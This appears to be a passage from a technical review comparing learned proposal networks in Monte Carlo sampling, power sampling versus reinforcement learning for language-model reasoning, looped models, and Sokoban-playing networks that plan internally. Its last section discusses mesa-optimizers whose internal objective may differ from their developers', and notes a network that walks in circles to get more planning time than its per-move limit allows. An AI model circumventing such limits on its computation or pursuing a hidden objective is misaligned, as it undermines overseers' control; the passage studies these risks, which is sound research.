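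Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that, for large systems, producing the training samples would take longer than running the local sampler. This extrapolates from the growth in steps they measured on systems of up to 256 spins. Limiting the training samples to a fixed number doesn't help, because the number of steps the learned sampler needed then grew exponentially with system size. A few difficult graphs caused most of the delay. With 128 spins and 2,048 training samples, the sampler accepted fewer than one proposal in 10,000 on 5% of the graphs.

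Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025), in *On the performance of machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo*, found a similar trade-off in the Curie–Weiss model, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. In this model, every spin pulls every other spin towards its own direction, and below a critical temperature most spins point the same way, either up or down. Local samplers slow down at the critical temperature by a factor of about √*N*. Training the network by ordinary gradient descent slowed down by the same factor, so the difficulty moved from sampling to training.

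With training time included, local moves alone reached the right degree of alignment fastest. The network helped when the sampler had to reach the "mostly up" state specifically, because a local sampler can get stuck in "mostly down". Even then, it helped only if the system was large enough and the training short enough. Del Bono and colleagues conclude that the network is mainly useful for jumping between states.

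### A case where learned moves win

In *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization*, Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025) then combined network proposals with local moves on a harder problem, searching for the lowest-energy arrangement of a three-dimensional grid of spins with random couplings. Their method, Global Annealing, adds local moves to sequential tempering. At each temperature, the sampler tried five network proposals per candidate and followed each one with 15 rounds of local moves.

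The baseline was population annealing, a leading method that works like sequential Monte Carlo with a falling temperature and uses no neural network. Both methods ran on the same type of GPU, and the times include training.

| Spins | Test problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | Population annealing was faster on most problems. On some hard ones it failed to reach a 90% success rate within about 550 seconds |
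| 2,744 | 10 | Global Annealing was faster. It took under 3,000 seconds on its worst problem, while population annealing took over 2,000 on its best |

Without the local moves, the learned method almost never solved a hard problem with 1,000 spins. Leaving the network's proposal probabilities out of the acceptance rule also made the method perform much worse.

The result for larger systems comes from ten problems, and both methods kept the settings chosen for 1,000 spins. Population annealing usually needs a larger population as the problem grows, but halving or tripling the population didn't improve its results relative to running time. Poor settings are therefore a less likely explanation for the result.

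Finding the lowest energy is also easier than sampling, because only one candidate has to reach the right arrangement, while a sampler has to visit every region in the right proportion. Global Annealing still found the lowest-energy arrangement even though its candidates didn't follow the correct distribution at intermediate temperatures. The study therefore shows an advantage for learned moves in optimization, but it doesn't resolve the failure to sample graph colourings.

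### When a fast, biased answer is the better buy

For *m* cases, the total cost of a corrected network is

$$C = T + m\,(c_{\text{net}} + n\,c_{\text{score}})$$

where *T* is the cost of training, *c*<sub>net</sub> is the cost of running the network on one case, *n* is the number of candidates the program scores exactly, and *c*<sub>score</sub> is the cost of each score. An ordinary sampler has no training cost but usually needs many more scores per case. An uncorrected network has the full training cost and needs no exact scores.

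Whether a learned proposal saves work depends mostly on how many problems one trained network can be used for. A gravitational-wave network can analyse every event of the type it was trained on. In the spin and colouring studies, each new set of couplings or new graph needed a new network, so the proposal had to save more work on a single problem than its training took.

Caldarola and colleagues trained their lensing network for about two weeks on one GPU. A standard sampler took about 4.5 days per signal on four processor cores, while the corrected network took less than two hours. By the fourth signal, the elapsed time saved exceeds the training time. Part of that gain comes from using more processors at once. They estimate that the number of likelihood calculations, a fairer measure, fell by a factor of 4 to 48.

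Corrected and uncorrected answers need the same training, so the choice between them depends on how much computation each takes after training. DINGO-T1 took about 9.5 days to train on eight GPUs. It then produces 100,000 uncorrected samples in less than five seconds, and correcting them takes another five to ten minutes on 64 processor cores.

The random error of a corrected estimate shrinks as the effective sample size grows, but the network's own error does not. If the true probability of a hypothesis is 50%, the typical random error is 5 percentage points with 100 effective samples and 1 point with 2,500. The table shows how many exact scores the program needs before the corrected estimate is as accurate as the network's own.

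| Sample efficiency | Network's error is 5 points | Network's error is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% (DINGO-IS, faster wave model) | 920 | 23,000 |
| 4.2% (DINGO-T1) | 2,400 | 60,000 |
| 0.06% (strongly lensed signal) | 170,000 | 4.2 million |

With less computation than this, correcting the answer makes it less accurate on average. The uncorrected answer is therefore the better choice when the network is already accurate and the efficiency is low. An accurate network can have low efficiency because efficiency measures the fit across all the unknowns at once. Dax and colleagues found that the network's distributions for individual parameters were often accurate even when the efficiency was very low.

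A biased answer can also be good enough for sorting through many cases. Caldarola and colleagues tested their uncorrected network on 1,000 simulated lensed signals. Its stated uncertainties were about right for every parameter except the merger time, where they were slightly off. They suggest using the network to pick out signals that may be lensed. Dax and colleagues expect that once the method covers neutron stars, whose mergers can also give off light, fast, uncorrected answers will help astronomers point telescopes at a merger soon after it happens.

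The correction is worth the extra computation when a conclusion depends on *Z*, as in deciding whether a signal is lensed, because DINGO's uncorrected samples provide no estimate of *Z*. It also helps with unusual inputs, for which a test on simulated signals is weak evidence of accuracy. Without importance weights, the altered noise would have looked like a black-hole merger.

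## How does explicit sampling compare with iteration learned inside the model?

An outer loop can improve a language model's reasoning by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and accepting or rejecting each new version. Training can instead move the extra computation inside the model, by changing how it writes out its reasoning or by having it run its hidden state through the same layers many times. In an October 2026 comparison on small models, the outer loop raised scores by a few points on moderately hard mathematics but gave no consistent improvement on harder problems. Reinforcement learning raised scores much more on both.

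In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The standard algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each solution with the others for the same problem.

### Sharpening the model's own distribution

Researchers disagree about what this training adds. On one view it mostly sharpens the model, making it more likely to give answers it already favoured. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this view by sharpening a base model (one without such training) at the time of use. Their method, power sampling, has the target

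$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

where *p(x)* is the probability the base model gives to the whole text *x*. They set *α* to 4, so a solution that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable under the target.

Low-temperature sampling, a common setting in language models, looks similar. It raises the probabilities of the next token to a power and picks a token without accounting for what could follow it. Suppose a solution can start with A, which has one possible completion, or with B, which has three equally likely ones.

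| Opening | Solutions | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, with probability 40% | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| B | Three, with probability 20% each | 60% | 84% | 16% |

The two methods differ by a lookahead term, the sum in this formula:

$$\pi_\alpha(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^\alpha \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})^\alpha$$

The sum is 1 for A and 3 × (1/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.04, for B. In real text, it covers every possible continuation, and there are too many to compute. A twist function would have to estimate this sum.

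Karan and Du avoid computing it by using MCMC. The program has the model write 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there at low temperature, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings test with the power distribution as the target. After ten rewrites, it adds another 192 tokens and repeats. The model supplies both the proposals and the target, so the method needs no training and no answer checker.

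On average, each rewrite replaces half of the text so far. With *N* rewrites per block, blocks of *B* tokens and a final length of *T* tokens, the sampler generates about *NT*/(4*B*) times as many tokens as ordinary generation. That is 8.8 times as many for an answer of 679 tokens, the average length on the main mathematics test, and 40 times as many for one that reaches the 3,072-token limit.

### The first results against reinforcement learning

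Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. Their tests included MATH-500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt for two of their three models.

| Model | Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
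|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen model, and did better on programming, which the GRPO training hadn't covered. Its very large lead on programming with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO training had made that model worse at programming.

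Most of the gain came from low temperature alone, which takes no extra computation. With the Qwen model on MATH-500, low temperature added 19.4 points and the sampler added another 5.8. Two rewrites per block gave a substantial part of the sampler's gain, and accuracy levelled off at about ten rewrites.

Power sampling also did well when each problem got several attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the share of problems solved at least once soon leveled off for GRPO but kept rising for power sampling, which eventually matched the base model. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar drawback of training in more recent models. After training, a model tends to solve a given problem either every time or never, and the base model solves more problems if given enough attempts.

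### Faster versions

The original sampler is slow because its rewrites have to run one after another. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, replaced them with sequential Monte Carlo. Their program writes 64 candidates in parallel and resamples them when the weights become too uneven. They prove that, among proposals that can't look ahead, sampling at a low temperature of 1/*α* gives the steadiest weights. A candidate's weight then falls most where the model is unsure of the next token. The program also raises *α* gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens to avoid discarding candidates too early.

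Two other methods keep the rewriting but choose better places to start. A solution may contain only a few decisions, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction, and a random cut usually falls in the middle of routine steps. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips blocks in which the model is confident throughout, starts rewrites just before uncertain tokens, and tries five rewrites at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. With 16 rewrites from each position, 63% of the final answers were distinct at these positions, compared with 47% at positions with little or no jump.

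The table compares the methods on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Accuracy | Original power sampling | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-SMC | 76.1% | 74.8% | Takes 1.5 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 18 times for the original |
| Entropy-guided, rewriting from any point | 75.8% | 74.8% | 1.1 to 4.5 times faster than the original |
| Entropy-guided, rewriting the current block only | 75.4% | 74.8% | 3.5 to 8.5 times faster |
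| Cutting at decision points | 79.0% | 73.1% | Same number of rewrites |

On programming, the entropy-guided method was up to 12.6 times faster than the original. Its accuracies come from the best of four settings, so they are slightly inflated, although the MATH-500 gain held up over eight repeated runs. Power-SMC is fast because a graphics processor can generate 64 candidates at once, but it still runs the model 64 times for each token of the answer, so it doesn't necessarily save computation.

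The two rewriting methods also differ in what they guarantee. Cutting at uncertain places makes some rewrites easier to propose than to reverse, and the acceptance test should correct for this. Zhou and colleagues include the correction, so their sampler still targets the power distribution. They also prove that in an idealized tree of solutions, the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of decisions, whereas with random cuts it may grow with the length of the text. Guo and colleagues omit the correction and describe their sampler as approximate. They detected no effect on the version that rewrites only the current block, but the other version shifted towards texts to which the model assigns higher probability.

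### A less favourable test

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the original power sampler on newer models. They trained their own comparison models with GRPO and limited every method to 8,192 tokens. They tested on MATH-500 and AIME, a much harder American school competition with 30 problems a year. In the table, ordinary sampling means sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next token.

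| Test | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

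Power sampling gained 2.35 to 3.50 points over ordinary sampling on MATH-500 and had no consistent effect on AIME. GRPO scored highest in every comparison, beating power sampling by about 10 to 11 points on MATH-500 and by 6 to 14 on AIME. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences between the untrained methods on AIME mean little.

Power sampling's gain on MATH-500 came mostly from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve with ordinary sampling. Over eight runs, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with ordinary sampling.

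On AIME, power sampling raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the target distribution itself may give it high probability.

A further experiment suggests why sharpening falls short. Zhang and colleagues generated each solution with the base Qwen3-4B model, but substituted the GRPO model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of GRPO's gain over 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the GRPO model does, recovered 35%. Accuracy was 14.7% with that opening and the base model's own top-ranked tokens at the points of disagreement, compared with 18.4% when the GRPO model supplied those tokens. Much of the benefit therefore comes from tokens that the base model ranks below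 another option, which a sampler that favours the base model's high-probability outputs will have trouble finding.

This doesn't show that the base model can't produce those solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once, about the same as the GRPO model's 61.4%. But a user still has to work out which of the 256 attempts is right.

### Why the studies disagree

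Part of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. Karan and Du measured large gains over sampling at a temperature of 1, while Zhang and colleagues started from a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the model's distribution. Against low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's gains on MATH-500 shrink to between 3.0 and 7.8 points, not far above the 2.35 to 3.50 points that Zhang and colleagues found.

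The strength of the trained models explains more of the difference. For the two Qwen2.5 models, the sampler recovered 61% and 70% of GRPO's improvement over low-temperature sampling. In the newer study, it recovered 18% to 27% of GRPO's improvement over ordinary sampling. The newer study's GRPO models were trained on a different, larger set of problems and had improved by about 13 points on MATH-500.

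The difficulty of the test also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) found that power sampling helped two 3-billion-parameter models on easier mathematics. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter model on AIME and another hard competition, it did worse than ordinary sampling, and reinforcement learning did best. But Zhou and colleagues found gains on AIME 2026 with Qwen3-8B, where low temperature scored 6.4%, the original power sampler 9.5% and their own version 10.3%. They averaged over 64 runs, so chance is a less likely explanation. Their main results don't include a model trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the gap with reinforcement learning better cuts could close.

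Prompts and grading can affect scores more than any of these methods. Ordinary sampling from the same Qwen2.5-7B model scored 64.0% on HumanEval in Azizi and colleagues' tests and 32.9% in Karan and Du's. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more informative than comparisons between studies. The power-sampling experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest models.

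### Is the sharpened distribution a good target?

Even a perfect sampler would help only if the power distribution favoured correct answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that existing samplers don't come close to sampling from this distribution. In their run of Power-SMC, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the final candidates shared only six distinct beginnings. The sampler was mostly selecting high-probability texts, which a simpler program can also do.

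Their simpler program writes 16 candidates at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. Choosing only among finished candidates, by highest average token probability, scored 67.2%. Selecting candidates while they are being written therefore seems to help, whether or not the weights are correct.

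Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the power distribution directly, using the reverse KL. With the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model scored higher than Power-SMC on MATH-500 (78.4% vs. 76.9%) and GPQA (41.0% vs. 35.8%). With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored lower on MATH-500 (43.6% vs. 46.6%). With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it collapsed into very short answers.

The target distribution itself causes the collapse. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 10-token answer has a total probability of 35%, while a particular 100-token solution has 0.003%. Under the base model, the huge number of possible long solutions makes up for this difference. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases the short answer's advantage from a factor of about 13,000 to about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and the number of long solutions may no longer be enough. Samplers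 that stop well short of the target distribution avoid the problem. Mittal and colleagues found the same bias when they trained models to produce the most probable text. One model's accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 19.6% when it controlled the length of its answers, and at 60.0% when the training ignored the token that ends an answer.

Power sampling can also interfere with majority voting, in which a program samples several solutions and returns the most common answer. Suppose that, in the earlier example, B's three solutions all reach the correct answer and A's single solution is wrong. The base model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, so a vote over many samples picks it. The power distribution gives it only 16% of the time, so the vote picks A's wrong answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling made voting over eight solutions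 less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. The average probability of a correct solution rose, but the probability of the most common wrong answer often rose more.

A developer can also train the model to do the sampler's work. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the power distribution is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning when the reward is the model's own log probability and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The paper uses this result to distill power sampling into the model's weights. The sampler then no longer has to run for each question, but any faults in the power distribution remain.

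### Networks that loop on their hidden state

Looped or recurrent-depth models, such as Geiping and colleagues' Huginn, apply the same layers repeatedly to their hidden state. If *e* is the encoded input and *h<sub>r</sub>* the hidden state after *r* rounds, then

$$h_{r+1} = f(h_r, e)$$

with the same function *f* every time. Unlike a sampler, the network has no separate score to accept or reject an update. Training has to make each round useful.

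Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them in the repeated block. Each extra round adds roughly as much computation as another 1.5 billion parameters would, so 32 rounds need about as much as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Accuracy on easy questions stopped improving after a few rounds, while accuracy on school mathematics problems kept improving for longer. But the later study *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found that more rounds helped only slightly when Huginn had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its working, and that it did far better when it wrote down the steps.

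Ouro, the model family in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, runs its stack of layers four times. Its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion. Running the layers four times takes about as much computation as running ordinary models with 5.6 and 10.4 billion parameters, so the design saves memory but not computation. Running them more than the four times used in training made the answers slightly worse.

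Much smaller networks have done well on puzzles. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained two-layer networks with 5 to 7 million parameters that repeatedly revise a draft answer and a hidden scratchpad. The networks solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 85% of a set of large mazes, compared with 55% and 75% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier design with 27 million parameters. They also solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from a few coloured grids.

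These results show that repeated computation can partly replace network size, but each network learned only one kind of puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined the earlier design in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). It found that repeated revision contributed much more than the hierarchical structure, and that much of the benefit came from revising during training. Explicit search is still the better tool for Sudoku, because a short backtracking program solves every valid puzzle and its user can read the rules it applies.

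### Planning inside Sokoban players

Search learned through training is easiest to see in recurrent networks that play Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional recurrent network by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search program or a model of the game. The network updates its hidden state several times before each move, and it solved more levels when given extra updates before its first move.

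Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's hidden state. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict for each square the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which the player would later push a box off it. The probes recovered whole routes before the network made the moves. The routes formed over successive updates, extending forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network changed them when they ran into obstacles. When the researchers edited the hidden state to contain a different route, the network usually followed it. The network developed these representations at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra updates.

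Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels in the network represent movement in particular directions, and certain filters extend a path one square at a time. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The network therefore compares alternatives and discards the worse ones, as an explicit search does, but it has no single list of candidates and handles each box separately.

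Sokoban is an unusually easy case for finding plans inside a network. The network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its hidden state is laid out like the board, so researchers can match each part of it to a square. A language model's hidden state has no such layout. Even so, several research teams took several years to find the plans, while an explicit search program can print its candidates at every step.

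The network had also learned to control how long it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024) that the network sometimes walks in circles early in a level, which gives it more updates before it pushes a box. It did this less when the researchers gave it extra updates at the start. Limiting the number of updates per move therefore doesn't fully limit the search, because the network can spread its planning over several harmless moves.

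### Computation, control and guarantees

On mathematics, reinforcement learning yields more accuracy per unit of inference compute than power sampling does. The base Qwen3-4B model's solutions to AIME problems average 3,248 tokens. By Karan and Du's formula, power sampling would generate roughly 50,000 tokens to produce a solution of that length. The GRPO model generates about 6,500 tokens and is correct far more often.

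Counting the compute used for training changes the comparison only for a model that answers few questions. One pass of GRPO over the 7,500 training problems in the MATH collection, with eight attempts at each, generates 60,000 solutions. Power sampling generates about eight extra solutions' worth of tokens per question, so it reaches the same total after about 7,700 questions. Training usually takes more than one pass and also requires updating the weights, which could raise this figure many times over, but a widely used model would still pass it quickly. Power sampling makes more sense for a new model, or for a subject without an automatic answer checker.

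No test compares looped models with the other two as directly. Huginn and Ouro learned to loop during their original training, on different data, so their scores can't be compared with those of a sampler running on an ordinary model.

| | Power sampling | Written reasoning after reinforcement learning | Looping on a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can read | Every draft, its probability and whether the program accepted it | One line of reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer | Only what probes can recover |
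| How an operator stops it | Between any two rewrites, keeping the current draft | At any token, possibly before there is an answer | By capping the rounds, though a network that acts over time may continue at its next step |
| What more computation guarantees | Convergence to the power distribution, if the acceptance test is exact | Nothing | Nothing, and rounds beyond those used in training may do harm |

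The drafts in the first column are themselves written reasoning, so they have the same weakness as the reasoning in the second.

The sampler's guarantee is also worth less here than in the black-hole analyses, where the target came from a physical model. The power distribution describes only what the language model finds probable. Mittal and colleagues tried adding a reward for correct answers to it:

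$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; p(x)^\alpha \exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here *r(x)* is the reward and *β* sets its weight. They trained models towards this target instead of sampling from it, and the models became more accurate and stable as the reward's weight increased. An outer loop could use the same target for formal proofs or code with tests. For an ordinary mathematics question, the checker needs the correct answer, which is available in training but not when someone asks a new question.

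## Does an outer loop remove the incentive to search inside the network?

An outer loop can make search inside the network less useful, but the incentive to search weakens only if training accounts for what the loop does. The usual training objectives for proposal networks don't, because they reward the network for matching the target distribution however much the loop searches afterwards. Designers can also restrict the network directly, and some of these restrictions have only minor drawbacks.

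### The argument for hard-coding the search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective may differ from the one its developers chose.

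Their paper suggests that building a search algorithm into the system, such as the hand-written tree search in programs that play Go and chess, could make mesa-optimizers less likely. The stronger this explicit search is, the less searching the network itself has to do. The paper doesn't test this idea.

The suggestion depends on an explanation of why a network would learn to search at all. To perform well, a system has to narrow down the possible ways of acting. Hubinger and colleagues measure this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Training can do the narrowing in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it by searching each time it receives an input.

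Suppose there are *N* kinds of case, each needing a completely different response, and training supplies *P* bits in total. Producing a network that can search with *x* bits of power uses up *f(x)* of them, and training has to divide the rest among the *N* kinds of case. It then favours the *x* that maximizes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P$$

The network can apply all of its search to the current case, so search becomes more attractive as *N* grows. With invented figures of *P* = 1,000 and *f(x)* = 10*x*², the best *x* is *N*/20, up to a limit of 10.

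| Kinds of case (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits of tuning per case | Total | Total without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Internal search adds only 1% to the total with 20 kinds of case, but doubles it with 200.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. In the replies to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the same chapter, one reader objected to the assumption that *f(x)* doesn't depend on *N*. Some logic problems are hard in general but easy when they have a particular structure, so an efficient search needs knowledge about the cases it will meet. Another reader pointed out that a single skill can serve many tasks, as it does in language models. In that case, the tasks don't need completely different responses, and training can divide its effort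 less.

### Adding an outer loop to the toy model

The formula contains no outer loop, and the extension that follows is not in the paper. If a loop contributes a fixed *b* bits of search to every case, the sum becomes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + b$$

The extra term raises the total by the same amount for every *x*, so the best *x* doesn't change. With 200 kinds of case, the best *x* is still 10, however strong the loop is. The conclusion that explicit search reduces internal search therefore follows only if we also assume that search has diminishing returns.

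Suppose the network supplies *x* bits of search and the loop supplies *b*, and the total, *s* = *x* + *b*, is worth *s* − *s*²/40. The first bit is worth almost a full bit and the twentieth almost nothing. With 200 kinds of case, the best *x* is now (20 − *b*)/3.

| Search by the loop (*b*) | Equivalent number of random candidates | Best *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 6.7 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 5.0 |
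| 10 bits | 1,024 | 3.3 |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 0 |

The loop now reduces search inside the network, but only by a third of a bit for each bit it supplies. This reduction requires the returns to search to fall relative to the returns to tuning. If performance instead levelled off as the whole sum grew, the same *x* would still be best.

The two kinds of search can also make each other more valuable. In the spin-grid experiments by Del Bono and colleagues, the network's proposals almost never solved a hard problem unless the program followed them with local moves. A loop like this could increase the reward for good proposals.

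A game from the forum replies illustrates diminishing returns. The player starts with a random string and takes ten turns. In each turn, the player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, which looks random. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, starts with 1. The reader who proposed the game meant it as a task where rules of thumb can't replace search, because nobody knows how to predict the result without computing the hashes.

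A network that picks its ten letters blindly wins about half the time, so learning to search internally could raise its success rate by 50 percentage points. If an outer loop tries ten different sequences and keeps one that wins, blind guessing succeeds 99.9% of the time. Internal search could then add only 0.1 percentage points, so training that rewarded the whole system's success would barely reinforce it.

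### What the training objective rewards

Designers seldom train a proposal network on the success of the whole system. More often, they minimize a KL divergence between the proposal and the target. In the hash game, the target would be the uniform distribution over winning sequences. Blind guessing has a forward KL of 0.69 nats from that target, and a network that matched the target would reduce it to zero. This possible improvement is the same however many sequences the loop tries.

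The same holds for the main training methods. *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (Gu, Ghahramani and Turner, 2015) uses the forward KL, and *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory* (2019) uses the reverse KL. Both are lowest when the proposal matches the posterior, so they reward a network for comparing alternatives internally if that brings its proposal closer to the posterior.

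Training can run through the outer loop instead. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) studies a method in which the network makes *K* proposals, the program averages their importance weights, and training raises the logarithm of that average. As *K* grows, the average approaches the normalizing constant *Z* whatever the network proposes, so better proposals raise the training objective less. The average training signal shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, but its random noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*K*. With 100 proposals, the signal-to-noise ratio is a tenth of its value with one. In a test on a simple model with 20 unknowns, an update with a large *K* was about as likely to raise a given parameter as to lower it.

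An outer loop can therefore weaken the training signal for every kind of improvement to the network, including internal search. If the network can represent the posterior, the outer loop doesn't change which network is best, so longer or less noisy training could still reach it. Rainforth and colleagues treat the weak signal as a defect and propose three modified objectives to strengthen it. A designer who wanted to discourage internal search by keeping the signal weak would have to give up some of the network's accuracy.

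Distillation reverses the loop's effect, because a stronger loop gives the network more to imitate. In the toy model's terms, a network that supplies *x* bits would learn to match the *x* + *b* bits of the combined system.

### Does matching the target require a search?

A network may be able to match the target without comparing any alternatives. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimization, which works out an answer for each new case, from amortized optimization, which learns a mapping from cases to answers. In a sampler with a proposal network, the loop does the direct optimization and the network does the amortized optimization. Millidge describes the risk of mesa-optimizers as the possibility that amortized training will produce a direct optimizer inside the network.

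Millidge tentatively considers the architecture the main obstacle to powerful internal search, which is hard to build with a fixed number of layers, no recurrence and no support for branching. One reader replied that the range of possible feed-forward networks is very large and that nobody knows whether it includes direct optimizers. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues even suggest that transformers work so well because their architecture favours learning an optimization process that runs within a single pass.

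Researchers also disagree about whether training would favour search in a network that could represent it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it might, because search can encode complicated behaviour compactly. For example, a short program can solve any maze, including one whose solution would take a very long list of turns to write out. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, argues that compactness matters little when the amount of computation is fixed. Comparing candidates uses computation and memory that the network could otherwise use to produce a better direct response. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. The networks that learned to plan in Sokoban are consistent with both positions, because they were recurrent and had to solve many different levels.

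John Wentworth, whose views the essay criticizes, responded that general-purpose heuristics and the recursive structure of search would still favour it. Part of the dispute is about the definition of search. The essay counts a process as search only if it evaluates many candidates, while Wentworth uses the term for any general method for solving problems.

Even a network distilled from a search may not search internally. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares such a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on rules of thumb, although years of careful calculation helped shape them. Training a network on a loop's results is therefore evidence that it has an incentive to reproduce the loop's answers, but not that it runs the same procedure internally.

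### Restricting the network, and the price

Even if the training objective rewards internal search, a designer can limit how much of it the network can do, most simply by limiting the network's depth. The ten SHA-256 hashes in the game take at least 640 sequential rounds, at 64 or more per hash, far more than a network with a few layers could carry out. A shallow network could still compare a handful of alternatives in parallel.

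How many extra draws a smaller network needs depends on the problem. *Efficient Modelling of Trivializing Maps for Lattice $\phi^4$ Theory Using Normalizing Flows* (2021) trained proposal networks for a physical field on a grid of points. The acceptance rate of the more flexible networks was still rising after the longest training runs, so their limit was training rather than network size. The simplest type was limited by what it could represent, which more training wouldn't have changed. By the sample-size rule, a small network that is 2 nats further from the target than a large one needs about seven times as many draws.

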